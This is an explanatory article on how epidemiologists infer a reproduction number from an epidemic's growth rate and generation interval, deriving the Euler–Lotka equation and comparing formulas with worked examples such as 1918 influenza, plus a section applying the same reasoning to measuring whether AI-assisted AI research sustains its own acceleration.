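# Inferring a reproduction number from growth rate and generation interval, in epidemics and in AI research

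## Growth rate, reproduction number and generation interval

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes over its whole course. The growth rate, r, measures how fast the outbreak expands. While r is constant, new infections per day rise in proportion to exp(rt), where t is time in days and r is measured per day. The generation interval is the time from an infection to an infection it causes. Epidemiologists can calculate R from r and the generation interval, and they often have to, because r is usually the first thing they learn about a new outbreak. Some researchers now try to do the same calculation for artificial intelligence, where AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems.

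### An invented outbreak

Suppose a virus reaches a city of several million where nobody is immune, and 100 people catch it on the same day. Each person infects two others exactly three days after catching the virus, so R is 2. On day 3 there are 200 new cases, and on day 6 there are 400. On day 30, after ten generations, there are 102,400 new cases.

If the interval were fifteen days and everything else stayed the same, R would still be 2. But the first 200 new cases would appear on day 15, and on day 30 the city would have 400 new cases where the faster virus produced 102,400. The doubling time, which is the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles, equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by r. The fast virus doubles every three days, at an r of 0.231 per day, and the slow one every fifteen, at 0.046 per day. R describes spread from one generation to the next but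 not how long that takes, a point that *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* makes in its opening paragraphs. The generation interval provides that timing.

Epidemiologists face the reverse problem of inferring R from r. Suppose new cases double every six days in two cities, so that r is 0.116 per day in each. The virus in the first city has a generation interval of three days, and the virus in the second has one of fifteen. When all intervals have the same length T, R equals exp(rT), a formula that appears in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two viruses in the Netherlands. R is then 1.41 in the first city and 5.66 in the second, because the first virus has two generations in six days to double the case count, while the second has less than half of one. To help readers remember this,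 Thomas (2023), in *What is the generation time of a disease?*, quotes the Cambridge mathematical biologist Julia Gog, who says that "each generation needs to do more work" when generations are less frequent.

An R calculated from an observed growth rate and an assumed generation interval is an implied reproduction number. Its accuracy depends on how accurate the assumed interval is.

### Why anyone wants R

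R is the average number of new cases each case causes, so each generation of cases is larger than the last if R is above 1 and smaller if R is below 1. R = 1 and r = 0 therefore both mark the line between growth and decline. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) point out in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* that r and R₀ − 1 always have the same sign. (R₀, the basic reproduction number, is R in a population where everyone can still catch the disease.) An official who only wants to know whether an epidemic is growing can therefore look at whether case counts are rising, without knowing R or the generation interval.

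The size of R determines how much transmission must be prevented before the epidemic stops growing. If a measure prevents a share p of all transmissions, each case causes R × (1 − p) new cases on average, which is below one when p exceeds 1 − 1/R. With an R of 2, the measure has to prevent more than half of all transmissions. The same expression gives the threshold for herd immunity, the point at which so many people have already had the disease that each remaining case infects fewer than one other person on average. Diekmann and his co-authors note that the epidemic continues past this point because the many people infected at that moment still infect some others.

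R also determines how far an epidemic spreads if nobody acts to slow it. Under the simplest assumption, that everyone is equally likely to meet and infect everyone else, the share of people who escape infection depends only on R₀. The table shows this share for a disease whose cases double every six days, under three assumptions about the generation interval.

| Generation interval (all equal) | Implied R | Share of transmission to stop | Share infected if nobody acts |
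|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.41 | 29% | 52% |
| 6 days | 2.00 | 50% | 80% |
| 15 days | 5.66 | 82% | over 99% |

All three rows fit the same case curve, but closing some venues and asking people to work from home might be enough to stop the epidemic growing in the first row, while even a strict lockdown might fail in the last.

Errors in the generation interval also do harm when cases are falling. Suppose cases halve every six days while restrictions are in force. If the interval is fifteen days, R is 0.18, and transmission could rise more than fivefold before the epidemic started growing again. If the interval is really three days, R is 0.71, and a rise of about 41 per cent would be enough. Officials who had assumed the longer interval would greatly overestimate how far they could safely relax restrictions. Gog warns that assuming too long an interval makes a growing epidemic look harder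 to control than it is, and a shrinking one look safer than it is.

Some epidemiologists think their field has paid R too much attention. In *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control*, Park, Bolker and colleagues (2022) call R the "strength" of an epidemic and r its "speed", and show that the two matter for different measures. An idealised vaccine or distancing rule cuts transmission by the same factor at every stage of an infection, and stops the epidemic if that factor is larger than R. Idealised contact tracing takes infected people out of circulation at a constant daily rate, which has to be larger than r, so officials don't need to know R to plan it. In all three rows of the table, isolating slightly more than one in nine of the remaining infectious people each day would stop the epidemic. Real measures fall somewhere between these two ideals, so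 working out R is most useful when the plan is to cut everyone's contacts or to vaccinate.

### What case counts can show

One can measure r from case counts without knowing how the disease spreads. If a city records 40 new cases on one day and 80 six days later, r is the natural logarithm of 80/40, divided by six, or 0.116 per day. With more days of data, r is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the counts. In *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, the basic method for r uses only the case curve, while the method for R also requires a distribution of generation times.

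The count also doesn't have to be complete. If laboratories find only one infection in five, the city records 8 cases and then 16, and r comes out the same. The estimate is distorted if that share changes during the outbreak, for instance when a new testing centre opens, or if reporting delays make the latest counts too low. Park and colleagues caution that epidemiologists have to correct for both. The method also requires exponential growth. Among the first few cases, chance dominates, and a disease with an R well above one can still die out. Much later, growth slows because so many people have already had the disease. The growth rate r is meaningful in between, when there are many cases but they still make up a small part of the population.

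Measuring R directly is much harder. It requires tracing each case's contacts, finding out which of them that case infected, and waiting until the case is no longer infectious. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains that epidemiologists often estimate R indirectly because the detailed information needed for a direct estimate is often missing, especially early in an outbreak, when an estimate would be most useful.

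### Who infects whom, and when

A fixed generation interval makes the arithmetic easy, but no real disease has one. If Ana catches a virus on Saturday and passes it to her flatmate on Tuesday, a colleague on Thursday and her mother the following Sunday, the generation intervals are three, five and eight days. The flatmate stays home with a fever and infects nobody. The colleague feels fine, goes to choir practice on Friday and infects four people, each with an interval of one day. Each interval describes a pair, the infector and the person infected, so a disease has as many intervals as there are such pairs.

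Epidemiologists therefore work with the generation-interval distribution g(a), the share of all new infections that come from a parent infection of age a. Its mean is T. The shape of the distribution also matters, because in a growing epidemic early infections have more time to produce further generations than late ones. The Euler–Lotka equation from population biology takes the whole distribution into account, and it gives a reproduction number of exp(rT) when every interval is the same.

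The distribution of generation intervals depends partly on biology, which determines how soon after infection a person can pass the virus on and for how long. It also depends on behaviour. When people isolate as soon as they feel ill, they prevent later infections, which shortens the average interval even though the virus hasn't changed. Park and colleagues collect several hints that the interval also differed between variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One study put the duration of infection at 13.3 days for the Alpha variant and 8.2 for the earlier virus, which would suggest longer intervals for Alpha. Others suspected that Delta had shorter intervals because it multiplied faster in the body. When a new variant overtakes an old one, its rising share of cases is therefore not enough to determine whether it is infecting more people per case or about as many people sooner.

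Generation intervals are hard to observe because people seldom know when they were infected. They do know when their symptoms began, so epidemiologists often use the serial interval instead, the time between the onset of symptoms in a case and in the person it infected. The two can differ a good deal for any one pair. A serial interval is even negative when the second person falls ill before the first, which cannot happen with a generation interval. Thomas recounts that scientists used closely traced clusters of COVID-19 in China and Singapore in early 2020 to put the mean generation interval at between three and five days. For an outbreak that doubles every three days, that range gives an R between 2 and about 3.2 if all intervals are equal, so between 50 and 68 per cent of transmission must be stopped to end the growth.

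### The same question about AI research

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, with or without human researchers involved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet." The wider loop already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, although this is the company's own figure and doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find the term is used so inconsistently that they prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up even when outside inputs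 such as human labour and computing power stay fixed.

As with a new disease, people can see how fast AI is moving before they can see why. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks its models and others can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, which is an r of about 0.17 per month. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on confidential data from inside the company. It found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR calls that share uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR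 found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show whether each improvement leads, through the research it makes possible, to more than one further improvement. If so, progress can sustain itself; otherwise the effect of each gain fades, and continued progress depends on more people and more computing power. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks the same question, uses the reproduction number to answer it, and stresses that progress can be fast whether that number is above or below one. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 and concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

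Inferring a reproduction number for AI research, as one does for a disease, requires a growth rate that includes only the growth caused by earlier improvements, just as an epidemiologist must not count travellers who arrived already infected as local transmission. It also requires a generation interval, here the time from one improvement to a further improvement it causes. Finally, it requires offspring that can be counted, as infections can, because each infection is a separate event with a parent and a person has either caught the virus or has not. Improvements to an AI system are harder to count because they vary in size, can have many parents and have no obvious unit.

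## Deriving the Euler–Lotka equation

Every new case of an infectious disease has an infector, who caught the disease some number of days earlier. One can therefore count today's new cases by sorting them according to how long ago their infectors caught it. Write b(t) for the number of new cases per day at time t, and n(a) for the rate at which an average case infects others at age a, meaning a days after catching the disease. The average covers everyone who caught it on a given day, including people who have since recovered or died and now infect nobody. The people who fell victim a days ago contribute b(t − a) × n(a) to today's new cases, and adding up over all ages gives

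b(t) = ∫ b(t − a) n(a) da

Mathematicians call this the renewal equation. In *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) derive it for mothers and daughters before turning to infections, and the counting works the same way for both.

Now suppose that cases grow at a steady rate r. The number of new cases a days ago was then smaller than today's by a known factor:

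b(t − a) = b(t) exp(−ra)

If cases double every six days, for instance, exp(−ra) is one half at an age of six days and one quarter at twelve. Putting this into the renewal equation leaves b(t) on both sides, so it cancels:

1 = ∫ exp(−ra) n(a) da

Demographers use the Euler–Lotka equation in this form. Epidemiologists want R in it, and R is the total of n(a) over all ages. The generation-interval distribution g(a) is n(a) divided by that total, so n(a) = R g(a). Substituting this and dividing by R gives

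1/R = ∫ exp(−ra) g(a) da

### Why late offspring count for less

Suppose again that cases double every six days, and that a woman infects one person almost immediately and another twelve days later. By then the city has four times as many new cases per day, so her second infection makes up a quarter as large a share of the day's total as her first did. The factor exp(−ra) is this relative weight. The right-hand side of the equation is the average weight over all offspring, and R is the number of offspring a case needs for their weights to sum to one. If the average weight is one half, R is two.

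Faster growth or longer intervals make the discount heavier, so R has to be larger to compensate. In a shrinking epidemic, r is negative, so the factor is greater than one and late infections count for more, because they occur when there are fewer other cases.

Euler used the same arithmetic to price life annuities in *General Researches on the Mortality and the Multiplication of the Human Race* (1760). At 5 per cent interest, a payment due in n years is worth (20/21)ⁿ of its face value today. Euler also treats the population problem in that paper, with the growth rate in place of the interest rate.

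### A worked example

Imagine a disease in which each case infects one person on day 2 and one on day 4. R is 2, and half of the generation intervals last two days and half four. The integral becomes a sum of two terms:

1 = exp(−2r) + exp(−4r)

With x = exp(−r), the equation becomes x² + x⁴ = 1, which is quadratic in x². Its positive solution is x² = 0.618, so x is 0.786 and r is 0.241 per day. Cases double every 2.9 days.

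An epidemiologist would instead infer R from r. Suppose she observes r = 0.241 per day in the case counts, and contact tracing shows that half of the intervals last two days and half last four. The discounts are 0.618 and 0.382, their average is 0.5, and R is the reciprocal, 2. If cases had grown at only 0.1 per day with the same intervals, the discounts would have been 0.819 and 0.670, their average 0.745, and R 1.34.

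We can check the result by counting cases. Suppose 100 people catch the disease on day 0. The number of new cases on any later day is the sum of the new cases two and four days earlier.

| Day | New cases | Ratio to two days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 2 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 300 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 500 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 800 | 1.60 |
| 12 | 1,300 | 1.63 |
| 14 | 2,100 | 1.62 |

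The ratio settles at 1.618, which is exp(2 × 0.241).

### Why R is above 1 exactly when cases are growing

Bouros, Gavaghan and colleagues (2025), in *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, give a short argument for this. They add up a case's offspring, discounted at a trial rate. At a rate of zero, the total is R. Raising the rate lowers the total, because every infection happens some time after the infector's own. The true growth rate r is the one at which the total equals one. If R is 2, only a positive rate can bring the total down to one, so the epidemic is growing. If cases in the example instead infect on average a quarter of a person on day 2 and another quarter on day 4, R is 0.5. The total then has to rise to reach one, which requires a negative rate. The solution is r = −0.22 per day, so cases halve about every three days.

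The argument works for any distribution of generation intervals, and the distribution affects only how far R is from 1. If the derivation applied to AI research without qualification, any steady exponential improvement would be enough to show, without any calculation, that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the derivation's conditions hold in AI research.

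Epidemiology has a few exceptions too. Diekmann and colleagues point out that the equation may have no solution if g(a) has a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of very late transmission falls off more slowly than exponentially. In that case, with R below 1, new cases decline, but not at a constant rate. Coste, Sait and colleagues (2026), in *The Cohort Net Reproductive Rate*, mention models in which a disease that is already widespread can persist with R₀ below 1. In those models, R₀ still determines whether a few cases can start an outbreak.

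Coste and his co-authors also consider cases of several types, such as mild and severe infections that spread differently. R₀ is then the average number of offspring for a case drawn at random from one generation. Researchers seldom know which generation a patient belongs to, so the authors propose averaging instead over people who caught the disease at the same time. The two averages can differ, but both are above one exactly when r is above zero, so the threshold is the same for either.

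### What the derivation requires

The first requirement is that the rates n(a) are the same for people infected last month and people infected today, and a lockdown breaks this. Wallinga and Lipsitch call the assumption of steady exponential growth untenable once control measures begin, and return to the renewal equation, using real case counts instead of the exponential curve. R on a given day is then that day's new cases divided by an average of earlier counts weighted by g(a). In the table, the 800 cases of day 10 divided by the average of 500 and 300 give an R of 2. If a lockdown on day 11 cut day 12's new cases from 1,300 to 520, dividing by the average of 800 and 500 would give 0.8. The calculation still assumes that g(a) stays the same, which is doubtful if the lockdown also makes people isolate sooner.

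The mix of recent and older infections also has to settle before the growth rate gives a reliable R. In the invented outbreak, an epidemiologist who measured r between days 0 and 2 would find no growth and conclude that R was 1. Between days 2 and 4 she would get 0.35 per day and an R of 2.7, and by days 10 to 12 her estimate of R would be 2.01. The early estimates are wrong because the initial cases all caught the disease on the same day, as might happen at a wedding or a conference, so the first few waves of infection stay synchronized.

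Euler came across such waves in human populations. Süssmilch (1977), in *An Illustration of Population Growth*, a translation of a text from 1761, presents a projection that Euler prepared for him. It begins with one couple aged 20, who have two children at each of the ages 22, 24 and 26 and die at 40, and whose descendants all do the same. After 300 years the population grows by nearly the same factor each year. *Euler and Süßmilch's Population Growth Model* reanalyses the projection with modern methods and finds a steady geometric trend with six cycles on top of it. As Diekmann and colleagues explain, such cycles normally grow more slowly than the trend and so become negligible beside it, unless every interval has exactly the same length. The invented outbreak also keeps its pattern, with no case ever occurring on an odd day, because all the intervals are even numbers of days. Real intervals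 vary enough to blur such patterns, but after a single large start this can take several generations.

The equation describes an epidemic with many cases, because n(a) is an average. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, about one introduction in five dies out by chance, even though R is 2 throughout.

There must also be enough people left to infect. If everyone mixes equally and a tenth of the city has become immune, R in the example falls from 2 to 1.8 and r from 0.24 to 0.20, so r measured late in an epidemic gives a lower R than the one at the start. Bouros and colleagues deliberately leave the depletion of susceptible people out of their model, and note that cases in it can therefore only grow or decline exponentially.

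The renewal equation has no term for travellers who arrive already infected, so it treats every case as infected by someone in the population. Imported cases can make a local epidemic with an R below 1 appear to be growing.

Finally, the derivation assumes that twice as many infected people cause twice as many infections, and that how a new case spreads the infection does not depend on who infected it. Neither assumption is quite true. Two infected brothers cannot both infect their father, so in small households the second case adds fewer infections than the first. Ancestry also matters if a fast-spreading strain passes its speed on to the next case, though mathematicians have learned to correct for this.

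### From Euler's annuities to epidemics

In his version of the equation, Euler assumed that births grow by the same factor every year and that a fixed share of each year's newborns survives to each age. The number of people alive per birth this year is then the sum of those shares, each divided by the growth factor raised to the power of the age. He also assumed that births are proportional to the whole living population, regardless of age, so one can solve for the growth factor from the birth rate and a survival table. In modern terms, n(a) is the birth rate multiplied by the chance of surviving to age a, and Euler's equation is a special case of the one derived above.

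Bouros and colleagues credit the general form to Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical demography, who derived it in the early twentieth century. According to Coste and colleagues, Lotka and Louis Dublin introduced the net reproductive rate in 1925 as the "ratio of total births in two successive generations". Two years later, William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a theory of epidemics that already contained a renewal equation. Diekmann and colleagues complain that people often remember the paper only for a simple special case. While few people have been infected, the renewal equation reduces to the one Lotka had studied for births.

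Epidemiologists nevertheless kept using several formulas to calculate R from r. Wallinga and Lipsitch showed in 2006 that each was the Euler–Lotka equation with a different assumption about g(a).

### Counting in generations and counting in days

In the worked example, the generations contain 100, 200, 400 and 800 cases, and so on, but no calendar day corresponds to a generation. The 500 new cases on day 8 consist of 100 from the second generation, 300 from the third and 100 from the fourth. Öcal and Stumpf (2025), in *The two-clock problem in population dynamics*, prove that the two ways of keeping time, by generation and by calendar, nevertheless match in the long run.

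Their result links two kinds of intervention. Suppose health workers isolate infectious people at a constant rate of 0.1 per day. Some cases in the example then never infect anyone, and R falls from 2 to 1.49. Now suppose that a vaccine instead divides all transmission by 1.49. The growth rate falls from 0.241 to 0.1 per day, equal to the isolation rate. Öcal and Stumpf show that whenever isolating at a daily rate d leaves a reproduction number F, dividing transmission by F leaves a growth rate d. In their notation, one function turns the daily rate into the logarithm of F, and its inverse turns that logarithm back into the rate.

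The Euler–Lotka equation is the case where F is 1, in which isolating people at a daily rate equal to r is just enough to stop the epidemic. With no isolation, F equals R, and dividing transmission by R brings growth to zero. Park and colleagues' distinction between the speed and the strength of an epidemic thus describes two ends of a single curve.

The identity extends to cases whose prospects depend on their ancestry. Öcal and Stumpf follow lines of descent over many generations and discount each descendant by the time taken to reach it. The growth rate r is the discount rate at which the total of discounted descendants neither grows nor shrinks exponentially across generations. When every case has the same prospects, each generation contributes the same factor, and this condition reduces to the Euler–Lotka equation.

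They apply this to a model epidemic in which cases partly inherit their latency, here the time between catching the disease and passing it on. For an R of 2 and a latency with a mean of five days and a standard deviation of one day, their formula gives a growth rate of 0.141 per day without inheritance. If 80 per cent of a case's deviation from the mean carries over to the people it infects, the rate is 0.162 per day, because chains of infection with short latencies tend to keep them and come to account for most cases. An epidemiologist who put 0.162 into the ordinary equation, with the same mean and standard deviation, would infer an R of about 2.2.

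Inheritance can also lower the growth rate. *Generalized Euler-Lotka equation for correlated cell divisions* (2021) solves for r in dividing cells, where R is 2 by definition. In one common model of how cells control their size, a slow division tends to be followed by a quick one, so fast lines don't stay fast and the ordinary equation overestimates growth. The generalized equation also predicted a lower growth rate than the ordinary one on experimental data.

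## How the shape of the generation interval changes the answer

In one estimate that Wallinga and Lipsitch quote, hepatitis C was spreading at 0.096 per year, with a mean generation interval of about 20 years. When they wrote in 2006, epidemiologists often calculated R as 1 + rT, which gives 2.9. Ecology textbooks recommended exp(rT), which gives 6.8. An R of 2.9 means that health officials have to prevent 66 per cent of all transmission to stop the epidemic, and an R of 6.8 means 85 per cent. (The paper prints the growth rate as 0.96 per year, but its sums use 0.096. At 0.96, the textbook formula would have each carrier infect more than 200 million people.)

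Both formulas are valid, since each is the Euler–Lotka equation with a different g(a). The average discount on the right-hand side of the equation, as a function of r, is the Laplace transform of g(a), and no two distributions have the same one. Anyone who picks a formula for R therefore also picks a distribution, perhaps without noticing.

### The formulas and the distributions behind them

The formula R = 1 + rT comes from the simplest epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infectious or recovered. An infected person becomes infectious at once, infects others at a constant rate, and has the same chance of recovering each day however long the illness has lasted. If the recovery rate is b per day, the chance of still being infectious at age a is exp(−ba). The generation intervals then follow an exponential distribution, g(a) = b exp(−ba), whose mean T is 1/b. Its average discount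 is

∫ exp(−ra) b exp(−ba) da = b/(b + r)

and the reciprocal is R = 1 + r/b, or 1 + rT. This is an odd picture of most infections, since it makes the moment just after infection the likeliest time to infect somebody else.

A more realistic model adds a latent stage, in which people carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on. Suppose people leave the latent stage at rate b₁ and the infectious stage at rate b₂. A generation interval is then the sum of two independent delays. The discount for a sum is the product of the two discounts, because exp(−r(x + y)) equals exp(−rx) × exp(−ry), so the two averages multiply as well:

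R = (1 + r/b₁)(1 + r/b₂)

Multiplying this out gives 1 + rT + r²/(b₁b₂), where T is the sum of the two mean durations. For a given T, the last term is largest when the stages are equally long, and it approaches zero as one of them becomes very short, which leaves 1 + rT.

Wearing and colleagues took this further in 2005 by dividing the latent period into m steps and the infectious period into n, which makes the length of each period more regular. With a mean latent period L and a mean infectious period D, their formula is

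R = rD (1 + rL/m)^m / (1 − (1 + rD/n)^(−n))

This formula reduces to the two-stage formula when m and n are both 1. *The Novel Coronavirus, 2019-nCoV, is Highly Contagious* (2020) applied it in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic with m set to 4.5. The paper drew n at random between 1 and 6 because the right value was unknown.

Many epidemiologists now skip the stages and use a gamma distribution, a family of curves that take only positive values and usually have one hump and a longer tail on the right. The mean T and the squared coefficient of variation κ, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean and then squared, fix the curve completely. The formula is

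R = (1 + rκT)^(1/κ)

In the lecture *Strength, speed and quickness*, Dushoff (2020) explains the effect of κ on R as compound interest. When κ is 1, the interest rT is added once, and R is 1 + rT. When κ is one half, the interest compounds in two steps of rT/2, and R is (1 + rT/2)², the same as for a latent and an infectious stage of equal length. As κ approaches zero, compounding becomes continuous and R approaches exp(rT).

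Epidemiologists routinely use the gamma formula. In *Modeling Disease Transmission Dynamics Using Wastewater Data and Population-Weighted Distance*, Palacio, Ensor and colleagues (2026) track respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections in infants, through Houston's sewage. Their model estimates a growth rate for each of 15 wastewater sources and converts it into R with the gamma formula, using a mean interval of 7.5 days and a standard deviation of 2.1 days. If infections doubled every week, the formula would give an R of 2.06. With the same mean, fixed intervals would give 2.10 and exponentially distributed ones 1.74.

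There is also a formula for intervals that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which Wallinga and Lipsitch trace to Dublin and Lotka in 1925:

R = exp(rT − r²σ²/2)

A normal distribution always gives some probability to negative values, but a generation interval can't be negative. The equation gives these negative intervals a weight above one, which raises the average weight and so lowers R. Marsh (2025), in *Reproduction Numbers R_0, R_t for COVID-19 Infections with Gaussian Distribution*, warns that the resulting formula mostly gives values that are too low unless the distribution is very narrow. Marsh uses COVID-19 intervals from Singapore with a mean of 3.86 days and a standard deviation of 2.65 days. About 7 per cent of a normal distribution with those values lies below zero. The formula can then never give an R above 2.9, and once growth exceeds 0.55 per day, faster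 growth gives a lower R.

Marsh's remedy is to cut off the distribution below one day. With German case counts and the Singapore intervals, the corrected calculation gives an R₀ of 2.8, compared with 2.3 for a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Some of that gap may come from the mean rather than the shape, because cutting off the short intervals raises the mean from 3.86 days to about 4.5, and a longer mean raises R by itself.

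| Generation intervals | Formula for R | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 + rT | 1 |
| Latent stage, then infectious stage | (1 + r/b₁)(1 + r/b₂) | ½ to 1 |
| Gamma | (1 + rκT)^(1/κ) | any |
| Normal, if narrow | exp(rT − r²σ²/2) | small |
| All equal | exp(rT) | 0 |

With enough observed intervals an epidemiologist can do without a theoretical curve. Wallinga and Lipsitch sort the observations into a histogram, spread each bar evenly over its width and calculate the average discount directly. If a share yᵢ of the intervals falls between ages aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ, then

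R = r / Σ yᵢ (exp(−raᵢ₋₁) − exp(−raᵢ)) / (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)

### Influenza in 1918

Wallinga and Lipsitch applied the formulas to the influenza pandemic of 1918. The median growth rate across 45 large American cities was 0.20 per day, so cases doubled about every three and a half days. For the generation interval they used a Japanese study of influenza A within households, leaving out people who fell ill at the same time as the first patient or who had probably caught the virus from someone other than that patient. The interval had a mean of 2.85 days and a standard deviation of 0.93 days.

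| Assumed intervals | R | Transmission to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.57 | 36% |
| One latent and one infectious stage | 1.65 | 39% |
| One latent and two infectious stages | 1.66 | 40% |
| Histogram of observed intervals | 1.73 | 42% |
| All equal | 1.77 | 43% |

The models with stages underestimate the reproduction number because their generation intervals vary too much. An exponential distribution with a mean of 2.85 days also has a standard deviation of 2.85 days. Adding stages reduces the standard deviation only to about two days, still twice that observed in the Japanese households. With the observed standard deviation, the gamma and normal formulas both give a reproduction number of 1.74, almost the same as the estimate from the histogram.

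For this disease, uncertainty about the interval matters more to a health official than the choice of formula, which makes little difference. The Japanese patients were infected about eighty years after 1918 with a different strain of influenza, and the study measured the time between symptoms within households, which may differ from the time between infections across a city. If the true mean in 1918 was four days, the upper limit on R would be 2.2 instead of 1.77.

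### Why equal intervals give the largest R

In the worked example from the previous section, each case infected one person on day 2 and one on day 4, R was 2, and cases grew at 0.241 per day. Using only the mean interval of three days would give an R of exp(0.241 × 3), or 2.06. The discount is 0.486 on day 3, 0.618 on day 2 and 0.382 on day 4, so it rises by 0.132 when an infection moves from day 3 to day 2 and falls by 0.104 when one moves from day 3 to day 4. Moving one infection a day earlier therefore adds more to growth than moving the other a day later takes away, so a disease with these uneven intervals needs fewer offspring per case to grow at the same rate as one whose intervals are all three days.

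This happens because exp(−ra) is a convex function of a: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about such functions, states that the average of a convex function is never smaller than the function evaluated at the average. The average discount is therefore at least exp(−rT), and since R is the reciprocal of the average discount,

R ≤ exp(rT)

for every distribution with mean T. The two sides are equal only when all intervals are the same, or when r is zero.

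The curve is also convex when r is negative, so exp(rT) is still the highest possible R in a shrinking epidemic. This maximum is below one, and R can lie anywhere between zero and that value. With exponentially distributed intervals, R reaches zero at a finite rate of decline. If infectious people recover at a rate of 1/15 per day, for example, cases cannot fall faster than 1/15 per day even if all transmission stops, because people who are already ill take time to recover. For a faster decline, 1 + rT would be negative, which is impossible for a reproduction number.

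For a growing epidemic, the mean generation interval alone sets no lower limit on R other than R > 1. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* compares several common distributions with the same mean and finds that the exponential gives the lowest R, but a distribution that varies more than the exponential can give a lower one. A gamma distribution whose standard deviation is twice its mean would lower the 1918 estimate to 1.35.

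The upper limit, exp(rT), overestimates the reproduction number by more when the standard deviation of the generation interval is larger relative to the doubling time. Dividing the normal formula by this limit gives exp(−r²σ²/2), which stays above 0.95 as long as rσ is below 0.32. Wallinga and Lipsitch give this as a rule of thumb that the limit is less than 5 per cent too high if the standard deviation is below 46 per cent of the doubling time. For the 1918 pandemic that threshold was 1.6 days, well above the observed standard deviation of 0.93 days. For hepatitis C, whose cases doubled every 7.2 years, the threshold is 3.3 years, and intervals averaging 20 years very likely vary by more than that. The rule is derived from the normal formula but works reasonably well for other distributions. If the intervals are exponentially distributed with a standard deviation at the threshold, the limit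 is about 4 per cent too high.

### When the shape matters

*Generation time in a discrete epidemic model with asymptomatic carriers* (2026) credits Nishiura and colleagues with a formula that expresses the logarithm of R through the moments of the generation interval, that is, its mean, its variance and further measures of its shape. The series begins

ln R = rT − r²σ²/2 + …

and continues with terms in r³ and higher powers. The normal formula keeps only the first two terms. When growth is slow the first term outweighs everything else, so only the mean matters, and every formula gives roughly 1 + rT. The differences between them begin with a term of about (1 − κ)(rT)²/2. The product rT, which measures growth per mean generation interval, therefore decides how much the shape matters.

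| rT | κ = 1 (exponential) | κ = ½ (two equal stages) | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0 (all equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.57 (influenza, 1918) | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.59 | 2.72 |
| 1.92 (hepatitis C) | 2.92 | 3.84 | 5.79 | 6.82 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 28.9 | 54.6 |

In the first row, cases double about every seven generations, and the shape of the distribution makes little difference. In the last row, even modest variation (κ = 0.1) almost halves the reproduction number. Wallinga and Lipsitch's two examples look so different because influenza cases took slightly more than one mean generation interval to double, while hepatitis C cases doubled almost three times within one.

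The same arithmetic applies to AI research, where nobody has measured the interval. If the whole process grew at the rate implied by Anthropic's four-month doubling time for task length, R would be between 1.5 and 1.7 for a mean interval of three months, and between 3 and 8 for a mean interval of a year. The lower figure in each range assumes exponentially distributed intervals and the higher assumes equal ones, so intervals that vary more than exponential ones would lower the bottom of both ranges.

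### Doing without the full distribution

Epidemiologists seldom know the exact shape of g(a), but they can often estimate its mean and variance. *A practical generation-interval-based approach to inferring the strength of epidemics* (Park, Champredon and colleagues, 2019) examined whether these two numbers are enough. It applied the gamma formula to examples based on Ebola, rabies and measles, and concluded that the formula often captures the relationship between r and R well enough to give robust estimates. *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* then used the formula to compare conflicting early estimates for SARS-CoV-2 within a common framework. In this formula, a longer or less variable interval raises R₀ for the same r.

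The mean generation interval usually deserves more care than the standard deviation. *A comprehensive estimation of country-level basic reproduction numbers R0 for COVID-19* uses a mean of 5.40 days and a standard deviation of 1.72, and finds that plausible errors in the standard deviation barely change R₀. If cases double every three days, the gamma formula gives an R of 3.2 with these values. Halving the standard deviation raises R to 3.4, and doubling it lowers R to 2.7. Making the mean one day longer instead raises R to 4.1.

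The gamma formula is still an approximation, and a careful epidemiologist might want limits that hold for any distribution. Cochran, Oancea and Pirjol (2024), in *Bounding the generation time distribution uncertainty on R0 estimation*, prove upper and lower bounds on R₀ that use only the first few moments. One lower limit of this kind takes only a few lines to derive. Draw the parabola that meets the discount curve exp(−ra) at age zero and touches it at age T(1 + κ). In a growing epidemic this parabola lies on or above the curve at every age, so its average over the intervals is at least as large as the average discount. But the average of a parabola depends only on the mean and the variance, and working it out gives

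R ≥ (1 + κ) / (κ + exp(−rT(1 + κ)))

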